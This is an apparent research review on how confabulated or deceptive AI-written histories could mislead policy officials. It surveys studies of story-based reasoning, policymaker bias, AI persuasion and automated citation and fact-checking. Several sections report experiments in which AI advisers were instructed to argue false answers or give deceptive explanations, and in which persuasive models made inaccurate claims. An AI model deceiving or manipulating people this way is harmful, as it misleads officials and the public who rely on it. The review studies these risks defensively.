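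Three analogies mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the usual lesson was that giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. In Korea, the United States had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China joined the war when American troops advanced towards its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French. Munich and Korea were both arguments for intervention, while Dien Bien Phu was a warning that the United States could lose too.

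President Johnson intervened in Vietnam but escalated gradually. The Munich analogy could explain why he intervened, but not why he held back from much heavier bombing or an invasion of the North. The Korean analogy could explain both, because officials feared that China would enter the war as it had in Korea. This is Khong's best argument against the sceptics, since an analogy chosen only to justify a war would not also explain its limits. A sceptic could still reply that China was a nuclear power on Vietnam's border, so officials had good reason to fear it without thinking about Korea.

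In October 1964, George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, had challenged the comparison with Korea. He pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and that the United Nations had backed its defence. North Korea's army had also invaded openly, whereas communist fighters were slipping into South Vietnam slowly. Johnson followed the Korean example anyway. *Analogies at War* explains this by arguing that people pick precedents for their surface similarities and then hold on to them despite contrary evidence. In *Making War, Thinking History*, Record considers the use of Munich in 1965 the worst misuse of the analogies he studied.

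The officials of 1965 had lived through the Korean War and mostly had their facts right, but they were mistaken in how they compared it to Vietnam. Someone who relies on a confabulated precedent could make the same mistake, and differences like those Ball listed might be missing from the account or false.

### When nobody remembers

Ball could object because he knew what had happened in Korea, but in many offices everyone who worked on a rule has since left. In August 1979, American intelligence agencies reported a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Politicians treated it as a new threat, nobody corrected them in time, and the dispute damaged the chances of an arms control treaty in the Senate. Soviet troops had been there since 1962, and Kennedy's government had known about them. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state in 1979, wrote in his memoir *Hard Choices* (1983) that the intelligence agencies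 had lost their institutional memory of these units.

The public administration scholar Christopher Pollitt argued in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that governments were becoming more forgetful, partly because of constant reorganisation, rapid staff turnover and badly kept electronic records. In *Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (2020), Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube and colleagues add that much of an organisation's memory is in the stories colleagues tell each other, and that different groups can remember the same events differently. A long-serving colleague can therefore pass on a false account as well as catch one.

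This research relies on case histories and interviews. It gives good reason to think that agencies forget, but it doesn't show how much more often their staff then accept false claims. An AI assistant could make the problem worse if staff save its answer in a file and their successors treat the file as the record. The invented West Ham match spread in a similar way, from an email to a plan to an official report.

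### How a clear story changes a verdict

Officials, like jurors, have to work out what happened from incomplete evidence. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story with causes and motives, then choose the verdict that best fits the story. They suggested that people make many policy and diplomatic decisions in a similar way.

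To test the idea, they played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial. It contained 50 statements for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. Every student heard the same statements. For each side, the statements came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had testified. The table gives the share who voted guilty:

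| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Order alone changed the share of guilty votes by as much as 47 percentage points. The groups averaged only about 32 people, so each figure is rough, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) recounts another experiment, in which people read statements from the same trial, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to "remember" statements they had never seen if those statements fitted the story behind their verdict. Similarly, an official who has accepted a brief's claim that thalidomide prompted Kefauver's hearings might later "remember" reading evidence for it that was not in the brief.

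People also supply missing motives. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud about lawsuits against large companies. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story. They inferred many of the links between events themselves, usually by guessing at the company's motives, and those who found a company liable most often attributed its conduct to greed. Only one student fully considered every legal test in the judge's instructions. Readers, like language models, may add a plausible motive to a regulatory history.

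Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, conclude that jurors give too much weight to whether a story is consistent and plausible and too little to whether its sources are credible. They add that people are more confident when they can think of only one coherent story. This is a particular concern with AI assistants, which usually give one fluent account in chronological order. The findings may not fully apply to officials, though, because officials can look things up, unlike jurors during a trial, and nobody in these experiments had to judge an invented history.

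### How politicians and civil servants read evidence

Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes experiments with 954 Danish city councillors. In one, researchers gave them made-up raw numbers on parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school did better. The numbers worked out to 84 percent of parents satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other, but the councillors weren't shown the percentages. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters got it right.

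The researchers told other councillors that one school was public and the other private, a distinction that is divisive in Danish politics. They ran the same test with road maintenance. Among councillors with the strongest views, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the figures supported their side, and 38 to 61 percent did when the figures did not.

More evidence did not help. In a third experiment, on rehabilitation after surgery, the researchers gave each councillor one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because supporters became more accurate while opponents changed little. The result was less clear when the public provider did better.

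A sample of about 1,000 ordinary Danes showed much the same bias as the councillors. The councillors knew the figures were made up, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real decision.

Professional staff are also biased. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Some interpreted a table about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as a study of minimum wages and poverty. The table was designed to mislead hasty readers. For example, if 225 of 300 patients who used a cream got better, and so did 84 of 100 who did not, then more users than non-users recovered, but at a lower rate (75 percent compared with 84 percent). The paper found that staff tended to interpret the data to suit their political views, even though their employers require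 them to be impartial.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops on evaluating development programmes. They asked people to predict a programme's effects, showed them results and asked again. People changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified. The range they were 95 percent sure contained the true effect was also 31 percent too narrow.

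The government officials initially expected better results than the researchers did and were more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. They also found that people took better account of uncertainty when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval, so presenting results more clearly may help.

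Another worry is that officials will defer to a computer. Researchers in the Netherlands gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In a second study, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, who also did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The ethnic bias did not appear this time, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more careful. These results are reassuring, but a prediction about a teacher is much easier to doubt than a well-written history.

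### Are policymakers unusually easy to persuade?

The evidence mostly suggests that officials are no more gullible than other people. Danish councillors misread figures about as often as the public, and officials at the development workshops were no more biased than researchers. In *The Biases of Policymakers*, Banuri and colleagues likewise describe policymakers as similar to average individuals. However, none of these teams tested belief in false histories, and the workshop samples may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the main workshops completed the survey.

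More plausibly, the job creates a demand for causal stories. A minister has to tell the public why a problem exists before proposing to fix it. In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016), Dercon, then DFID's chief economist, listed "political narratives that need to be supported" among the constraints on officials' use of evidence. But this kind of pressure may make people defend a story they already have rather than accept just any story.

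Christensen and Moynihan offer some evidence for this in *Biased by Design?*. They asked Danish politicians and members of the public to justify how they had interpreted policy information. Having to do so reduced bias among the public but made politicians more likely to stick to their beliefs. The reduction came mainly from politically interested voters, which is evidence against the explanation that politicians differ because people with strong political interests become politicians. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that the job itself teaches politicians to hold their ground, though they did not design the experiment to test this. A false history would then be most persuasive to politicians who already wanted to believe it, and a true one might not change their minds.

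Officials may also lack the time or the colleagues to check. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research themselves and may rely on briefings. The Cuban episode shows what can happen when nobody remembers the facts. I find this explanation the most convincing for a minor regulation, where few people have strong views and fewer know the history.

The evidence for it is indirect, though, because none of these researchers varied how much time officials had or whether an experienced colleague was present.

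The evidence suggests that policymakers have ordinary biases and work in conditions that can make a false history hard to catch, particularly if it supports a policy they already favour. It does not support the idea that they are especially credulous.

Expertise and review should protect officials to some extent. Hastie and Pennington watched four judges consider two of the trials they had given to mock jurors. The judges spent much more time than the jurors assessing whether witnesses were credible and whether the evidence supported each conclusion, though four judges are too few to prove much. But the judges also often reached a verdict by comparing the case with one they remembered, so a false memory of a precedent could mislead them.

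Officials also want good evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found that Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies and valued large studies more than small ones. Telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A short, credible briefing can therefore change policy, which is good when the research is sound. The experiment did not test whether mayors would have spotted a false briefing.

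Discussion with coworkers may reduce some biases, according to another experiment by Banuri and colleagues. They also warn that staff know how to get around formal safeguards, for example by choosing sympathetic reviewers or burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes. Even a reviewer with a reason to disagree needs to know the facts from another source, because asking the same AI assistant may produce the same false account.

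## Experiments on people who read or talk with AI

People can learn to distrust an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers, but usually only if someone tells them the answers were wrong, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact scale model of the Earth. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, which in most groups was an AI model told to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

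On the first four questions the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer:

| Experiment and adviser | People | Learned the right answer each time? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
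| 2, AI | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the second experiment, students who got no feedback followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. The 61 percent figure from the first experiment is less alarming than it looks, because the students were very unsure about the fifth question and about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

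The third experiment was a harder test. The fifth question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the adviser was always arguing for a false answer. Nearly half the students still gave in to the adviser that had always been wrong, if nobody had told them about its mistakes. (The gap between 48 and 38 percent is small enough to be chance.)

These students had noticed some of the errors. When they disagreed with the AI during the first four questions, they ended up accepting its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But rejecting a false answer did not make them more suspicious of the next one. An official who corrects one wrong date in an AI-written history may similarly keep trusting the rest of it.

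Confidence helped people resist persuasion, but only when they had reason to be confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that someone who had the right answer and was 50 percent sure of it would give it up 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for someone who was 90 percent sure. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while people who liked thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. An official asking about an unfamiliar rule is likely to be at the less confident end of this range.

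The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants recruited online. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the humans 65 percent. A perfect record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers often knew little about the questions, so the experiment didn't test how an AI compares with a well-informed colleague.

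Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. On the first disagreement, people sided with the AI 83 percent of the time. The conclusion may understate how much a good record adds, because the AI was usually right on that first question but right only half the time on the last. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, a perfect record raised agreement from 74 to 90 percent.

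The researchers told the adviser in these experiments to lie, so its lies weren't confabulation. When GPT-5 was arguing for the right answer, about 5 percent of conversations still contained a false statement, which is closer to confabulation. Typically, one detail was wrong in an otherwise correct argument. Nearly half of these cases involved the billiard-ball question, where the model repeatedly got the scaled-down height of Mount Everest wrong.

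Policy staff are mostly in the same position as the students who got no feedback. Someone who asks an AI why a threshold exists and puts the answer in a memo may never find out if it was wrong. But staff can look things up, whereas the researchers excluded participants who did. Participants also earned nothing for being right.

### A false answer with a reason attached

Some students in the third experiment saw only one line stating the adviser's answer. They changed their minds on the fifth question 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students who had a conversation with the adviser. So most of the effect came from the argument, not from the AI's disagreement alone.

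Even a sentence or two of explanation from an AI can affect what people believe. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. For 300 participants, it also gave a reason, written by GPT-3. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the AI supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

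A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true headlines by another 0.72 points. Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison is weaker because they had not planned it in advance, and because an honest explanation can't change someone's belief much if they already have the right answer.

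Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines, and the researchers recommend teaching people to spot bad logic. This would not help much with the false history of the 1962 drug law, because the error is in the facts. If thalidomide really had led Kefauver to open his hearings, the lesson about disasters would be fairly reasonable, so a reader has to check the dates to find the error.

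In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people who rated themselves as better informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as a reason, but they had no objective measure of what people knew.

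### Many claims, some of them false

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, each told to change the person's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

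Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (a door-to-door method based on listening and building rapport), moved opinion less than telling them only to be persuasive.

Models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

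*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Two four-hour coaching sessions with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

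The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This fits the idea that making more claims is what made the AI more persuasive, but the slower AI also wrote far fewer words, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

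The finding most relevant to false histories is that people could not tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An official could feel the same about a false history with a date and a name in every sentence.

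The AI also changed what people did, at least on a small scale. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and conversations with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human effect, or an effect of the AI on a new donation decision. Fading is less reassuring in policy work, because an official may write the recommendation the same week, and the false account then stays in the file.

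### Chatbots and campaign videos

Two studies by overlapping teams reached opposite conclusions about whether chatbots persuade better than ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 10,000 Americans and found no advantage for chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested 19,145 people and found that chatbots were clearly more persuasive.

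| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Seven newer models from four companies |
| Instructions | Listen, build rapport, use simple language | Persuade, with or without advice to use information |
| Typical length of chatbot's side | 258 to 281 words | 614 to 757 words |
| Human comparison | A 3-minute video, then 30- to 60-second campaign ads | A 30- to 60-second video on one issue, and a 2025 result for the other |

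Both studies measured support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition. In the first 2025 experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points. In 2026, a video raised it by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3. The effect of the videos, which were the human benchmark, barely changed, so the larger gain in 2026 seems to come from the chatbots.

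The cause of their improvement is harder to identify because the models, the instructions and the length all changed together. The instructions plausibly contributed, since the 2025 team based theirs on deep canvassing, which performed poorly in the large British study.

The evidence on the second issue, a higher minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers borrowed the video's effect from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots' effect would still be larger if the video's unadjusted figure of 9.7 were used.

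The 2026 results also suggest that a history does not necessarily become more convincing with every fact an assistant adds. Telling models to use information made no difference to persuasion overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 to 11 points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The most persuasive conversations urged people to take some action, such as calling a representative.

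Labeling text as AI-generated may not be an effective safeguard. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots identify themselves as AI and others claim to be human. Which identity a chatbot claimed made no detectable difference, either immediately or five weeks later.

### Warnings and suspicion

Telling people that an AI may be trying to persuade them protects them more than telling them it is an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short notice before a political conversation with an AI, telling them that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that models sometimes make unintentional mistakes, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut opinion change by about 48 percent. Without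 it, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. People who also learned which side the AI would take were no better protected than those who saw only the notice.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, which is a good sign. But Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. The debates they used usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who becomes wary can rely on their own opinion, whereas an official who doesn't know why a rule exists has nothing else to rely on.

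The Jones experiments give some reason to doubt that warnings work. The instructions told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but in the second experiment they still adopted its answer about nine times out of ten. Every participant saw this warning, so the experiments can't show whether they would have trusted the adviser even more without it.

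Suspicion can also make people reject the truth. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to change their minds while staying truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other political side.

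In the group that saw the strongest version of this message, persuasion fell by 28 percent. The share who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34 to 22 percent. These participants wrote and argued more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. They were also less willing to support politicians who use AI to gather information on policy.

Neither study tested whether people became better at separating true claims from false ones, which is what a policy office needs. A warning that makes staff doubt everything equally might lead them to reject a correct history. Telling them which parts of a history most often need checking, such as motives and causes, seems more promising, but neither study tried this.

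### Changing only the causal link

The events in the false history of the drug law are mostly real, but the causal link between them is false. To measure how much harm the false link does, researchers would have to give two groups the same events and change only the causal explanation. None of the AI experiments described here did this.

Danry and colleagues came fairly close to isolating the effect of a causal story, since they kept the verdict the same and added an explanation. But the explanation also contained new claims, and readers may have responded to those instead of the story itself. The large British study included an instruction to use storytelling, but each model chose its own facts.

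The murder-trial experiment by Pennington and Hastie did hold the evidence fixed, and putting it in story order changed many verdicts. The experiment didn't involve AI or the insertion of a false cause. Together these results make it likely that a coherent causal account persuades people more than a list of the same events, but they don't establish how much more.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have given invented regulatory histories to working policy staff and measured what they decided. Most participants in the studies above were students or online volunteers, and most outcomes were answers on a scale.

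The models were also told to persuade, whereas a research assistant is told to inform. This could make real assistants less persuasive, since they have no reason to pile up one-sided claims, but it could also make them more persuasive. In the Jones experiments, which presented the AI as a neutral adviser on factual questions, confidence shifted by as much as 48 points, compared with about 5 to 15 in typical studies of political persuasion. Part of the gap arose because the experiments used questions that people were unsure about and had the AI always disagree. Still, a question about why a rule exists is closer to these questions than to a political debate, and the official asking it may be less on guard.

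A better experiment would start with about six obscure rules whose origins historians have established from the records. For example, a ministry might have required firms with 50 or more employees to file a report, and chosen 50 because its old computer system could not process reports from more firms. For each rule, the researchers would write two one-page histories with the same dates, people and documents. One would give the true reason, and the other would say that the ministry chose 50 to spare small firms the cost. The true reason suggests that a ministry with a modern system could lower the threshold, while the false one suggests leaving it alone. A third version would list the events without connecting them, to show what the causal link adds.

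Each participant would read one history per rule, true for some rules and false for others. All could search an archive containing the documents that settle whether each history is true. Half would have ten minutes per rule and half would have an afternoon, and the researchers would record which documents they opened. Participants would then recommend keeping, changing or repealing each rule and explain why. The main result would be how much more often people made the recommendation favoured by the false history when they had read that history than when they had read the true one. It would also be useful to know how many people noticed the error, and whether those who did changed their recommendation.

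This experiment would be expensive mainly because policy staff are hard to recruit. Suppose 40 percent of people would recommend keeping the threshold after reading the true history and 55 percent after reading the false one. With one decision per person, each group would need about 170 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were only 5 percentage points, each group would need about 1,530. The main workshops where Vivalt and Coville studied policymakers would not have filled even one group of 170. Having each person judge six rules would reduce the number of people needed, but not to a sixth, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

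Participants would have to know it was an exercise, since planting a false history in a real decision would be wrong. They might take less care than they would at work, or more if they suspected a test. Running the exercise inside a training course that staff already attend would make it more realistic and let the researchers show everyone the true records at the end.

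## Checking a history against the records

An official who doubts an AI-written history can check it against documents instead of asking the assistant again. This takes five steps:

1. Split the account into single claims, keeping words such as "led" and "because" that state a causal link.
2. Find a record for each claim, preferably one that somebody made at the time.
3. Confirm that each cited source exists and is the document the assistant named.
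4. Read the passage and decide whether it says what the assistant claims.
5. For each causal link, look for evidence that one thing brought about the other.

Software now does the third step well, is less reliable at the fourth, and has had little testing on the fifth.

### Whether the source exists

Researchers usually check whether a court case or statute exists by searching a database, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it was invented. Suppose an assistant invents 6.57 percent of its case citations, GPT-5.1's rate in the drafting test, and a free database lacks 10 percent of real cases. Out of 1,000 citations, about 66 would be invented and 93 would be real but missing from the database. Even if every search for an invented case failed, only about 41 percent of the failed searches would be for invented cases.

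*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported rates of false legal citations depend on how much the database used to check them covers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, deals with this by leaving out any citation that can't be confirmed or ruled out from its collection of statutes, such as a royal decree missing from the collection. A policy office could similarly label each source real, invented or undecided.

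Finding a source in a database doesn't prove that it's real. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the fakes to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both copied the fake case into their databases as text, with links to other fake cases. The publishers removed the text within a few days.

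Comparing answers from several models is an easy first check. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 academic citations from ten models and found that agreement among at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5 to 95.6 percent. Agreement is probably much less useful for checking claims about why something happened, because several models may have learned the same mistaken story from the same web pages.

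### Whether the source supports the claim

Liu and colleagues, who ran the drafting test, also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark for programs that check legal citations. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are the hand-checked answers about court decisions mentioned earlier.

They gave AI agents access to the free database CourtListener and to web search, then tested them on 390 of the excerpts. The table compares GPT-5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8:

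| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names and numbers caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed decisions caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page numbers caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors caught | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The last row matters as much as the others. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 would catch 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch 63 and raise about 20. In a document with fewer errors than these excerpts, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

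Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds, apparently because it treated a failed search as proof that a case was invented. GPT-5 confirmed one unlisted case by finding a court document that quoted it. The same method would also work for a committee report that is missing from a database.

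In earlier results that Liu and colleagues described on a Princeton blog, GPT-5 caught 82.8 percent of all errors, including 84.0 percent of misdescribed decisions but only 18.2 percent of wrong page numbers. They attribute the low page-number score to free databases often leaving out the official page numbers. The revised figure of 52.8 percent is still uncertain by about 16 points either way.

Models also miss errors for reasons other than access. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on real citations that the researchers had altered. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to the wrong case, but only 37 to 61 percent of wrong page references in court opinions. They missed errors because they accepted citations to cases on the right topic. When told to check the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

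This mistake is especially easy to make with a history. Claim 5 is that Kefauver wanted to prevent another thalidomide. A page about Kefauver, drug testing and thalidomide is on the right topic for that claim, even if it contains nothing about his motives.

### Checking claims automatically

Most claims in a history have no case number to look up. FActScore (2023) introduced a common way to check such text. A model splits a biography into small facts, and the program checks each one against retrieved evidence. The score is the share of facts that are supported. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects by rewriting vague references, removing irrelevant claims and searching Google. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

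Such scores give every claim equal weight. If a checker rejected only claims 4 and 5 of the false drug history, the account would score 5 out of 7, or 71 percent. A wrong month would lower the score as much as a wrong motive, although only the motive is likely to affect an official's decision.

The checkers are also more reliable when they accept a claim than when they reject one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label 300 claims. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. If it can't find evidence for a true claim, it gives that claim the same label as a false one. A rejection is therefore a reason to check further, particularly when the claim concerns an obscure regulation.

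Older checkers do badly on long research reports. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), one of them, SAFE, correctly judged 55.9 percent of claims in reports by deep research agents. A program that accepted every claim would have scored about 60 percent. Huang and colleagues built an agent that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, and it scored 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. These scores may be too high, because experts had revised the answer key after seeing arguments from the same agent.

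The experts had doctoral-level training in the subjects, but at first they got only 60.8 percent right on a hidden set of claims with known answers. Most of these claims were false, and the researchers had written many of the false ones to be hard to spot. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' evidence, the experts reached 90.9 percent. When an expert had been right and the agent was wrong, the expert kept the right answer in about five cases out of six, so the experts were not simply deferring. This favours letting software gather the evidence and a person judge it, though policy staff often know less about a rule's history than these experts knew about their fields.

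Finding the right evidence is much of the difficulty. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the correct documents replaced those the systems had retrieved. On one set of climate claims, adding poorly chosen evidence made language models less accurate than they were with none.

Automated checkers can make mistakes even when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines several models. It averaged 79.5 percent on 11 datasets that supply the source text, about the same as the best published system. The score is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Two of the component models, tested alone, each missed about a third of unsupported claims. The product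 normally also checks causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson turned that feature off for the test, so the results don't measure how well that feature works.

### True sentences in a misleading story

Splitting an account into small facts can remove the error that a checker is supposed to find. Claim 4 is that thalidomide's birth defects led Kefauver to open his hearings. A program might split it into "thalidomide caused birth defects" and "Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry", which are both true, and leave out the false claim that the first led to the second.

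An account can also mislead without any such word. These three sentences are all true, for example: "In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. Senator Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work." But most readers would wrongly assume that the hearings began after doctors found the link.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test from errors like this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model rewrite them with the events in a different order, and asked checkers to compare each version with the original text. In one example, a man is violent before a break-up, but the reordered version makes his violence look like a response to his former partner's date with someone else.

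FActScore scored 50.45, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model behind it, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.23 when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result in the main comparison. Much of the failure therefore came from splitting the text rather than from the model. Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that compares the order of events. It did over 8 percent better than earlier methods that split the text. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

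Some recent checkers keep more of the context. *ElementCheck* (2026) judges whole sentences and did better than VeriScore on the claims both could assess. But *ElementCheck* acknowledges that its method only partly handles evidence spread over several paragraphs and broader causal inference, both of which a regulatory history usually requires.

Formal logic can help check numerical claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that tests financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 false ones. It also notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers may infer more than it states. Human fact-checkers already allow for this with labels such as "half true", which the rating scale used in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) applies to statements that are partly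 accurate but omit important details or context.

### How researchers test a cause

Historians begin with source criticism, which means asking who wrote a document, when, for whom, and how the writer knew what it reports. Kefauver's speech of April 1961 is better evidence of his aims than an article the FDA published decades later, because hindsight can distort later accounts. But he also meant the speech to win votes, so it gives the reasons he chose to state in public. A private letter giving the same reasons would strengthen the evidence that he believed them. Historians also ask whether sources are independent, since ten articles based on one press release are little better than one.

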